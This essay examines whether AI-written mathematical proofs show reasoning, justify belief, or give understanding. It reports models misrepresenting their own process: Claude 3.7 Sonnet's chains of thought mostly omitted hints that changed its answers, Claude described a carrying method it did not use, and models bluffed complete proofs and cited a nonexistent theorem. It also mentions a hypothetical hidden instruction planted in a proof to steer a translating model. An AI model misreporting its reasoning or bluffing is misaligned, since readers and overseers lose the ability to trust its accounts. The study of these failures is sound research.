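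Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results, though nobody seems to have done so in print. His claim is plausible, because models have since written long proofs that a single wrong step would have invalidated. But a model can correct its mistakes along the way if it works with a proof checker, which the models Apple tested didn't have.

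### Proofs marked by hand

By March 2025, models did about as well as top human competitors in mathematics contests that ask only for a numerical answer. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for proofs. The researchers began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Each model tried every problem four times. For each problem, two judges with olympiad experience marked the attempts out of seven.

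Of the models released before the contest, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%, with 10.3 points out of 42. The best model the team added later, a May version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 12.6. Seven of the eleven models in the final table scored two points or less.

The objection from process predicts this gap between answers and proofs. If training rewards only final answers, a model learns whatever produces them, including habits that are useless in a proof. Models often checked a few small cases and then asserted the general claim. On a problem that asked for all integers with a certain property, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, then gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. The models also nearly always presented their work as complete, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

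Four months later, models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. The low scores therefore reflected how developers trained models in early 2025, not a limit on what such models can do.

Bluffing has been slower to disappear. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. Each relied on an important claim that it didn't justify. In one, the model called its key premise "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", although the premise was false and was the point at issue. Eight proofs from an older, cheaper model are a small sample, but they show how a model can imitate a proof, in this case by using the language mathematicians use to cite a known theorem when no such theorem existed. Lean would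 have rejected that step because it had no formal proof.

### What the intermediate text contributes

Other researchers have interfered with the chain of thought itself. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some of the models also learned to write out the search that leads to the path, using examples generated by A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the distance to the goal. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check every line that a model writes in the A* format.

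The researchers then shuffled the search records, so that each maze in the training data kept its own correct path but came with a different maze's record. They also trained a model on paths alone. The table gives the share of test mazes that each model solved after training on 500,000 examples.

| Intermediate text in training | Mazes like those in training | Cave-like mazes of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
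| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

Training on the wrong records did not reduce accuracy, and it improved accuracy on the unfamiliar mazes. With a different set of training mazes, the model trained on wrong records solved 89.1% of mazes like those in its training, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The researchers got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, but they did not test any large commercial models.

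So intermediate text can help even when it isn't a valid derivation of the answer, but this doesn't show that the models were only imitating. The mazes in the table's middle column have exactly one direct route between any two cells, and a model couldn't have memorised the route through a maze it had never seen. A model that solves 83% of them must be working out the route somewhere, and if the written search has nothing to do with the maze, it must be doing so in the network's internal calculations. Valmeekam and colleagues have therefore shown that a model can work out an answer even when the steps it writes down are imitation.

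In 2024, researchers at New York University, including William Merrill, went further and replaced the readable chain of thought with strings of dots. The models could still solve some artificial problems, such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, because each dot gives the network another round of calculation. The models were small and needed special training to use the dots. Merrill told Quanta Magazine, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

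Full-sized reasoning models write real sentences, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer straight away, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. A step's score is the average size of the two movements:

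score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

For example, suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 10% when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, so altering it changes the model's confidence by half a percentage point or less on average.

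On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These are recent open models, so the finding extends beyond the systems of 2024 and 2025. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

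Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In some cases a model wrote out a correct check of its work but did not use it, and gave the wrong answer. The researchers could correct up to about half of these errors by adjusting the network's internal activity so that the model used the check.

A step can score low and still contribute to the answer. If a result appears twice, altering one statement of it may change little because the other is still there. The score is also approximate, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. By the same measure, somewhere between 40% and 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect.

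### How a model adds 36 and 59

When a network's words don't show what it is doing, researchers have to look inside it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36 + 59 =". They approximated the network with a more readable one, in which individual units respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 9. Then they traced which units led to the answer and tested the result by switching groups of units on or off in the original network.

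Researchers found two calculations running side by side when the model added 36 and 59. One estimated that a number in the thirties plus a number near 60 comes to somewhere in the nineties. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The method is exact whenever the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers.

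When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The calculation they had traced involved no carrying, so Claude had imitated the way people explain addition without using the method they are taught.

Retrieval does play a part, because the model calculates the last digit by something like looking up an entry in an addition table, as people who know their tables do. But the units involved were also active in very different texts, including one where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number, so it wasn't recalling a stored answer to one sum.

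Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish the explanations a model gives after answering from the text it writes before answering, and they point out that people's explanations of their own thinking are often unreliable too. The addition study concerns an explanation given afterwards, so it shows that a model can describe its own method wrongly but doesn't measure how faithful a chain of thought is.

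The study gives a small example of what Bender and Koller said was missing, an internal state with an interpretation that one can test for truth, such as "the sum ends in 5." Asperti and colleagues ask about much more, a record that the model keeps up to date through a whole proof. Researchers don't seem to have traced a model's internal states in this way while it writes a research-level proof.

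### Limits on a single pass

Some critics argue from mathematics instead of experiments. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can't reliably combine two lookups to find, for example, a person's grandparent in a large enough family tree. A model can get around this with a chain of thought. It can write "Anna's mother is Berta" and then "Berta's mother is Clara", so that each step needs only one lookup.

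Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue more broadly, in *Hallucination Stations*, that the amount of computation a model performs depends on the length of the question and not on its difficulty. For an input of N tokens, a model performs roughly N² · d operations to produce the next token, where d is the size of the list of numbers that represents each token. On their system, a small Llama model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or algebra.

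Sikka and Sikka's theorem is that if a prompt contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems can't be solved within a given time limit but can be solved with more time. Sikka and Sikka also count an answer that is right by accident as a hallucination, so their theorem formalizes the idea of being right for the wrong reason.

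The limit applies to a single pass through the network, and a reasoning model makes a new pass for every token it writes. After T tokens, the total work on their own estimate is

(N + 1)²d + (N + 2)²d + … + (N + T)²d,

which grows roughly as T³d/3 once T is much larger than N, however short the question. Complexity theorists, Merrill among them, have proved that a suitable transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. That result shows what some set of weights could do, and doesn't show that training will find it.

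Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help. They argue that a single step may be too hard for one pass, and that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. The first point doesn't apply to most ordinary algorithms, which consist of many easy steps. The second is sound, but it describes a practical limit that people share. Their example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes if one checks them all. An algorithm from 1962 gets the answer in under a billion steps, and a model with access to a computer can write a program that uses it and run that program.

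The theorem applies even less well to models that use tools. As Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* puts it, "Agents do not run inside the assumptions of the proof." Sikka and Sikka themselves say that several models together, or models combined with other software, can do more than one model alone. They also argue that one model can't in general verify another's work on a hard enough task, but this limit doesn't apply to formal proofs checked by Lean's kernel, which isn't a language model.

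### Proving Euclid again

If models only imitated human proofs, one might expect their proofs to look like the human ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), using all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a model received only the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. The researchers compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

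The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus, but about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. The researchers call this style "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer results it had already proved made almost no difference.

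Proposition 18 of Book V shows the contrast. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof cites none of them and works directly from the definition of equal ratios, which says that for all whole numbers m and n, ma is greater than, equal to or less than nb exactly when mc is greater than, equal to or less than nd. A direct argument can compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is greater than nb, and m(c + d) is likewise greater than nd. If n is larger than m, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. By assumption, mc compares with (n − m)d in the same way, so the proposition follows.

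The *Elements* is among the most widely reproduced books in mathematics, and models have surely learned from many copies of it. A model that retrieved the nearest text would most likely give Euclid's own argument. The different route therefore counts against the crudest version of the imitation theory, in which a model recites a stored proof with small changes.

This evidence counts for less against Kambhampati's version of the objection. Modern textbooks also prove these theorems, often in other ways, and a model could have absorbed its style from them. A stable style doesn't show reasoning either, since a system that pieced fragments together consistently would also have one.

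Some of the difference may also arise because the models had to cite everything they used, while Heath's text leaves many definitions unstated. Li and colleagues classified about 68% of the Opus proofs as following Euclid's logic at a different level of detail, and about 27% as taking a different path. The validity of those different paths is better evidence of reasoning than the style. Human experts reviewed the flagged errors and found that 26 of the 1,395 Opus proofs were wrong, and Opus then corrected all 26. An automated check found no errors in the proofs by the two newer models. But all these theorems are more than two thousand years old, so the study is weaker than new results at ruling out help from remembered proofs.

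### When the chain of thought is unfaithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the calculation that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2025, a team at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of such cases. In the rest, it presented the answer as if it had worked it out from the question alone.

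A chain of thought can be unfaithful, so one that looks sensible doesn't show that the model reasoned sensibly. Kambhampati and colleagues report that people who see one become more willing to accept a wrong answer. Bubeck gives these texts more weight. Asked how OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's conjecture, he told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that people could "just go and look at it", but OpenAI had released a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw text of their reasoning models, so outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on the models that proved the famous theorems.

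But an inaccurate written explanation isn't evidence that the model didn't reason. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the intermediate tokens as a store for the state of a calculation, which the model carries from one pass to the next, rather than as an explanation in English. A shopkeeper's tally marks can keep a correct count even if a customer reads them as a drawing. Even if the words don't describe the reasoning, a critic who claims that the model is only retrieving still has to show that nothing else in the system is doing the reasoning. In both the maze and addition experiments, models reached answers by calculations that their words didn't describe.

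A model may be able to solve a school problem within a few passes, so most of its chain of thought can be decorative. When a problem needs far more computation than one pass allows, the model has to carry information forward in the tokens it writes, whether or not a person can read that information there. The share of decorative steps on competition problems is therefore a poor guide to what happens during hours of work on an open question.

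Kambhampati and colleagues also exempt a model's calls to other software from their criticism, because those calls must have a meaning outside the model. A line of Lean that a model submits for checking is one such call. It either advances the proof or fails, regardless of the surrounding text.

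## The objection that a model's proof does not justify belief in a theorem

A person can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem without having a proof of it. If a leading number theorist says that a result is true, a student is right to believe it. But a mathematician who wants to publish the result can't offer the number theorist's word in place of a proof. Philosophers call the kind of reason that a proof supplies "mathematical justification". The objection from justification is that a model's proof doesn't supply it. Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before language models existed, after two mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem.

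### The four colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians took ten years to notice that it was wrong, as Gonthier recounts in *Formal Proof*.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They listed configurations, or arrangements of neighbouring regions, and showed that the smallest map must contain at least one of them. Then they showed that a map containing any of them can't be the smallest, because a smaller map would need five colours too. This contradiction means that no map needs five. Kempe had tried the same strategy with four cases, but Appel and Haken needed 1,834 configurations, according to *A 50-year-old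 computer-assisted proof* (2026), and a computer program checked each one.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem had changed what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments* (2017). He held that traditional proofs are surveyable, meaning that a person can understand and verify them as a whole. Nobody could do this for the 1976 proof. People believed the computer's part because they trusted the computer, and that trust rested on experience with hardware and software. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that the four colour theorem was the first theorem known a posteriori, that is, from experience and not by reasoning alone.

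Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking every step. A reader might manage either without the other. A two-page proof from a chatbot can be surveyable in both senses, but the Riemann proof is too long for either. It has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping.

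Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that traditional proofs also depend on experience. Someone who works out on paper that 347 × 89 = 30,883 relies on having copied the digits correctly and on the written digits not changing. People are also worse than computers at routine calculation, so a proof that avoids computers may be more likely to contain an error. The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complicated for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently.

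Some human-written proofs aren't surveyable either. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra, runs to around 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers and books. Easwaran (2009) writes in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that no one person has been able to follow all of it. Mathematicians accept it anyway, so either they are wrong to or a proof doesn't have to be surveyable by one person.

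Tymoczko was right that belief in the four colour theorem depends partly on a machine having worked properly. But a program that checks every case of an argument does something different from one that collects favourable examples. Lawrence Paulson, who builds proof assistants, draws this contrast in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023). For example, extensive calculations suggest that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody accepts them as a proof.

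### Why a nearly certain test is not a proof

If reliability were all that mattered, mathematicians would accept some arguments that they in fact reject. Easwaran's main example is the Miller–Rabin test, a fast way to find out whether a large number n is prime. The test picks a number below n at random and does a short calculation to see whether it is a "witness" against n. A prime has no witnesses. If n isn't prime, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses. So if n isn't prime, the chance that k random picks all fail to find a witness is at most

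(1/4)ᵏ.

With 20 picks, that is less than one in a trillion. Even someone who first thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against n being prime should then put the chance of a mistake below one in a billion. The classification of finite simple groups is surely less certain than that, since the people who worked on it expect it to contain errors. Yet mathematicians call the classification a proof and the test result merely strong evidence. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good reason for this distinction.

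Easwaran answers that a proof must be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps. Suppose an author publishes the 20 numbers that did not count against n. The reader can repeat each calculation, but can't tell from the page whether the author picked the numbers at random. For example, 9 isn't prime, and the numbers from 2 to 7 are all witnesses to that, but 1 and 8 are not. An author who reported only 1 and 8 would make 9 look prime, even though every calculation was correct. The reader therefore has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random, and a deductive proof doesn't require such trust.

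Jackson (2009) disputes this answer in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, arguing that such tests pass any suitable version of Easwaran's standard. Readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers, although Easwaran says that they then have a new piece of evidence and not the author's proof. Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability don't explain why mathematicians reject these tests completely. Easwaran offers his standard mainly as a description of what mathematicians do and leaves open whether they ought to do it.

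Transferability helps in thinking about AI because it directs attention to the proof rather than its author. Easwaran writes that in a transferable proof, "nothing about the method by which the propositions were generated is essential." It would make no difference whether the propositions came from a professor, a dream or a language model. Computer proofs that are too long to read are borderline cases for him, because a reader can rerun the program and check any part of the reasoning, but can't go through all of it.

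### Unreliability and missing intentions

The philosophers Fenner Tanswell and Ásgeir Berg give the fullest statement of the objection from justification in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025). They argue that the justification people get from a model's proof "can never be properly mathematical", no matter how reliable models become.

Tanswell and Berg reject as too hasty the argument that models make too many mistakes, though they give examples of such mistakes. Early models could recite the standard proof that √2 is irrational, but often failed to adapt it to √3 or √23. Students also get many proofs wrong, and they still deserve credit for the ones they get right. An argument from unreliability would also grow weaker as models improved.

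They have more sympathy for an argument about intention. The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris hold that a written proof reports an activity, much as a travel diary reports a journey. The activity starts with an intention to prove the theorem, which leads to narrower intentions, such as proving a lemma, and the written proof reflects this plan. According to the argument, a model that writes "We need to show" has no plan to report and is only imitating such a report, just as an accident in a paint factory might produce something that looks like a Jackson Pollock but isn't a painting.

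Tanswell and Berg don't base their case on this argument. They worry that it unfairly changes the standard, ruling out AI simply because mathematics is something only people do. They add that it is controversial whether an AI could have intentions, and that most mathematicians would use a correct proof without asking about its author's state of mind.

Their caution seems right for a further reason. Hamami and Morris explain how human proofs come about, but a text can be good evidence even if it wasn't produced that way. A made-up travel diary may still give correct directions from Vienna to Trieste, and a reader with a map can check them. If the model lacks intentions, it might deserve no credit for the proof, but a reader who follows the proof could still have reason to believe the theorem.

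### Addition and quus

Tanswell and Berg rely instead on a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's writings on following a rule. It involves an invented operation called "quus", here written ⊕. In the version they use, quus agrees with addition until the total passes some enormous limit L. What it gives beyond the limit doesn't matter, so let it be 5:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x + y is at most L
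x ⊕ y = 5, if x + y is greater than L

Suppose L is 1,000. Then 36 ⊕ 59 = 95 and 400 ⊕ 500 = 900, as in addition, but 700 ⊕ 600 = 5. Someone who had tested a model only on totals up to 1,000 couldn't tell from its answers whether it had learned addition or quus. Testing it on totals up to a million would rule out this quus but not one with a limit of two million, and some version of quus fits any finite record of right answers.

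The same is true of any pattern learned from examples. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 fits the rule "double n", but it also fits

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6)(n − 7).

The long product is zero for every n from 1 to 7, so both rules give the same seven numbers. For n = 8, "double n" gives 16 and the longer formula gives 5,056.

A departure needn't involve large numbers. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. They apply the same reasoning to definitions and rules of inference. They argue that training on finitely many examples can always produce a pattern that departs from the intended one somewhere, though they don't claim that a model actually follows a rule like quus, or any rule at all. A perfect record therefore gives only probable grounds for trusting a model's next proof, just as passing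 the Miller–Rabin test gives only probable grounds for believing that a number is prime.

An obvious reply is that people also learn to add from finitely many examples, so a schoolteacher's record fits quus as well as a model's does. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, which makes them likely to extend examples in the same way, and that long experience shows differences between people are rare and easy to correct. They say models are more like an alien intelligence, and experience shows that models go wrong in strange ways. Tanswell and Berg therefore argue that the danger of having learned a different rule is real for models in a way that it isn't for people, without doubting all mathematical knowledge.

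This answer keeps the argument from counting equally against trust in people, but it makes the argument depend on evidence about how models behave. Quus by itself can't distinguish models from people, since every finite record fits it. Tanswell and Berg had set aside the argument from unreliability because evidence about models' behaviour changes. If long experience can justify trust in people, it should eventually be able to justify some trust in models. A defender can appeal to shared biology, which models lack however well they behave. But biology matters here only because it helps to explain why people go on in the same way, and something else might explain why models do.

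Looking inside a model can partly explain why its unchecked answers might be reliable. Anthropic's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gives some reason to expect correct last digits in sums nobody has tested. It gives less reassurance about the rest of the answer, which the model only estimated. Kripke's sceptic would reply that any mechanism might behave differently outside the range people have examined, but Tanswell and Berg say they aren't arguing as sceptics. Nobody can yet explain a research-level proof in this way, so for now their worry about trusting a model's unchecked word is reasonable.

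The possibility that a model has learned quus is a reason not to accept a theorem merely because a model with a good record asserts it, but it is no reason for readers to doubt a proof whose every step they have checked. If the model writes "700 + 600 = 5" in the middle of a proof, a reader who knows how to add will see that the line is false. If the model's odd behaviour never shows up in the proof, it doesn't affect the proof. Similarly, if the model uses a word in a deviant sense, the reader will take the word in its usual sense, and any step that depends on the deviant sense won't follow.

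Tanswell and Berg largely accept this. They grant that a proof which people can check in the usual way would provide mathematical justification, whoever or whatever wrote it. But they deny that people can really check a model's proofs this way once the proofs become at all complex, and they call the possibility "largely a mirage". The word "never" in their conclusion therefore depends on a practical claim about how well people can check proofs.

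### The reverse centaur

The practical claim uses an image from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur has a human head directing a horse's body, and here the word means a person who makes the decisions while a machine helps, such as a chess grandmaster who trains with a computer. In a reverse centaur, the machine makes the decisions and the person watches for errors, like a driver who must be ready to take over from a car's autopilot. Doctorow argues that people do this job badly because they can't stay alert for something that hardly ever happens. A mathematician who checks a model's proofs has the same job.

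Tanswell and Berg think that a model's proof is harder to check than a colleague's. Studies of how mathematicians read proofs suggest that they often read for the main idea and ask whether the methods suit the problem, although some eye-tracking studies suggest that they read line by line. Reading for the main idea works when the author is competent and writes in good faith, because people tend to make mistakes in familiar places. A model can go wrong anywhere, including in routine passages where no trained mathematician would make a mistake. Its fluent style also makes the proof look as if a careful person wrote it. If models become more reliable, their errors will become rarer and readers less alert, so Tanswell and Berg conclude that checking will get harder.

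There is evidence for parts of this objection. A trusting reader could easily pass over the false premise that Gemini 2.5 Flash presented as a known theorem. But experts catch such errors when they look for them, as Ernest Ryu did in ChatGPT's failed proofs. Kempe's mistake shows that readers may also be slow to catch an error when the author is human and the style is familiar. Tanswell and Berg themselves cite studies in which journal referees often didn't check correctness thoroughly. If that is how mathematicians usually read, many of them already believe published theorems partly on trust.

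Readers can have better grounds for believing a stronger model's proofs even if, as is plausible, checking gets harder as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 proofs from a weak model are wrong and an alert reader catches 16 of them. If the reader accepts all the correct proofs, 4 of the 84 accepted proofs are wrong, or nearly 5%. Now suppose that a better model gets only 10 of every 1,000 proofs wrong and a bored reader catches just 3. Then 7 of the 997 accepted proofs are wrong, or 0.7%, even though this reader catches a much smaller share of the errors.

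Tanswell and Berg could answer that mathematical justification does not depend on percentages, but then a reader's poor average at catching errors doesn't matter either. Someone who has followed a three-page proof and understood why each step holds has the same reason to believe the theorem whether a colleague or a model wrote it, even if they might have missed an error in another proof. The reverse centaur is a serious problem for long proofs in ordinary prose, especially if mathematicians have to deal with hundreds of them, but it doesn't show that checking always fails.

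### What mechanical checking leaves of the objection

A reader too tired to check an ordinary proof could use autoformalisation, in which a model translates the proof into a formal language and a proof assistant such as Lean checks the result. Lean's kernel applies the same programmed rules to every line, with none learned from examples, so it would reject "2 + 2 = 5" on line 1,389 as readily as on line 1.

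Tanswell and Berg reply that the translation still comes from a model, so the problem of deviant concepts returns at that stage. If the checker rejects the formal proof, the original may still be valid, since a translation can spoil a valid argument in many ways. If the checker accepts it, the translation may have made the theorem trivial, assumed something extra or proved a different result. They also imagine a cheat who writes a dense fake proof and hides in it an instruction to translate an easier theorem instead. Someone could check the formal proof for such tricks, but they would again be a reverse centaur, reading a text that is even harder to follow.

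They are right that a failed check doesn't refute an informal proof, and an editor who rejected papers because of one would treat some authors unfairly. Their case against acceptance is weaker, because it conflates whether the original prose proof is correct with whether the theorem is true. Learning that the theorem is true doesn't require a faithful translation of the prose. If the formal statement expresses the theorem, any proof of it that the kernel accepts is enough, even one that has nothing in common with the original.

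The person who checks a formal proof therefore doesn't have to search all of it for tricks. For example, in formalizing the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, a careless model might define "x is even" as "there is an integer k with x = k", leaving out the 2. Every integer would then count as even, and Lean would accept a proof of the theorem. A reader can find this mistake in the definition without looking at the proof. The cheat's hidden instruction would show up in the same way, as a statement of the wrong theorem. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who says that unreliable models do no harm when they generate formal proofs of theorems "we have already stated". That condition answers most of their worry, provided that people get the statement right and allow no extra assumptions, which can take expertise when the definitions are long.

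Checking of this kind largely answers the argument from quus, because it no longer matters what pattern the model learned. It also leaves the reverse centaur with a much shorter text to review. It does less to answer the older argument from the four colour theorem. Nobody has read the whole Riemann proof, so people who believe the theorem because of that proof rely on computers having run correctly. Tymoczko would have called their knowledge a posteriori, and the logician Dag Prawitz, who agreed with him about the four colour theorem, would presumably say the same here. But Prawitz also thought that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has said that you can "choose your level of paranoia", since anyone who doubts one machine can run the check on another.

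Whether this amounts to mathematical justification depends on what the term requires, and Tanswell and Berg never settle on a definition. They discuss three standards, which are surveyability, transferability and fixability. A proof is fixable if experts could easily correct its errors without substantial new mathematics. They find difficulties with using surveyability and transferability to separate the proofs mathematicians accept from those they don't. A short proof from a model can meet all three standards. The Riemann proof clearly fails only the requirement that a person be able to take it in as a whole, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fails that too.

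A proof is surveyable if a person can both verify and understand it. A proof assistant can do the verifying, but people still have to understand the proof themselves. Critics who still find something missing from a checked proof usually mean this understanding.

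## The objection that mathematics is human understanding

People who make the objection from understanding mostly accept that AI-written proofs are correct. They argue that the main goal of mathematics has always been to understand why theorems are true, and that a proof nobody understands doesn't achieve this. This view is much older than language models, and critics of AI usually trace it to a 1994 essay.

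### Thurston's question

In the essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Thurston, who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1982, chose not to begin by asking how mathematicians prove theorems. That question, he wrote, assumes that they share one settled practice of proof and make progress by proving theorems.

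He took the dispute over the four colour theorem as evidence. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the computer's work, because people who believed the theorem still wanted to understand it. He also described newcomers to computing who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

Thurston had a personal reason to write the essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article criticizing speculative mathematics that used his work on three-dimensional spaces as an example. He had never published a full proof of his main claim about those spaces. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he had described the understanding a teacher hopes to give students and avoided the question of reliability.

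One of Thurston's examples supports both sides. Experts quickly believed Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The checking then turned up a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year, and help from Richard Taylor, to close it and show that the experts had been right about the ideas.

### Rav's oracle

Yehuda Rav made a related point with a thought experiment in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999). He imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any mathematical statement is true, such as the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, even though it would give mathematicians everything they could wish for if they wanted only to know which statements are true.

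His reason was that mathematicians invent concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Someone stuck on a conjecture may define a new kind of object or find a link to another field, and these often matter more in the long run than the conjecture itself. With an oracle, nobody would need to do this.

People might keep doing mathematics even if an oracle could tell them which conjectures are true. Carl Friedrich Gauss published six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave, though he knew after the first that the theorem was true. Mathematicians would presumably still look for the reasons behind the oracle's answers, and they would waste less time on false conjectures. But the oracle would take away the reward for being first to settle a question, which much of the profession depends on.

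David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that mathematicians created value by introducing new concepts but earned a living only by proving theorems. The arrangement worked because a person could rarely solve a hard problem without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of one. Bessis thinks his own best work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, but he made his name by using one of them to prove a well-known conjecture. An AI system can now get credit for a theorem without producing any concept that people can use.

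He gives an example from early 2026. Volunteers had spent years on a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's theorems about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, and they wanted definitions and lemmas that others could reuse. A company called Math Inc then used AI to produce a complete formalisation of about 200,000 lines, which proved the theorems but offered little that anyone could build on. Because nobody else could now get credit for finishing first, much of the incentive to do the slower work was gone. Rav feared something close to this, although Math Inc was formalising known proofs rather than finding new ones.

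### The Standard View

Rav was arguing against what philosophers call the Standard View, which holds that an informal proof is good because it corresponds to a formal proof. On this view, the one-sentence proof that the sum of two even numbers is even justifies the theorem because someone could expand it into the ten formal lines.

Philosophers who hold the view disagree about how closely an informal proof must match a formal one. Yacin Hamami requires that translating the informal proof into a formal one be routine for a mathematician. Jody Azzouni requires only that the informal proof indicate that a formal one exists, and Jeremy Avigad allows for a good deal of work to fill gaps and correct errors. Azzouni argues that the view explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are right, since on this view they are all responding to whether a formal proof exists.

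The philosopher James Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value". A proof has epistemic value if it serves the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs. On their view, producing formal proofs would not be enough to make a machine an ideal mathematician.

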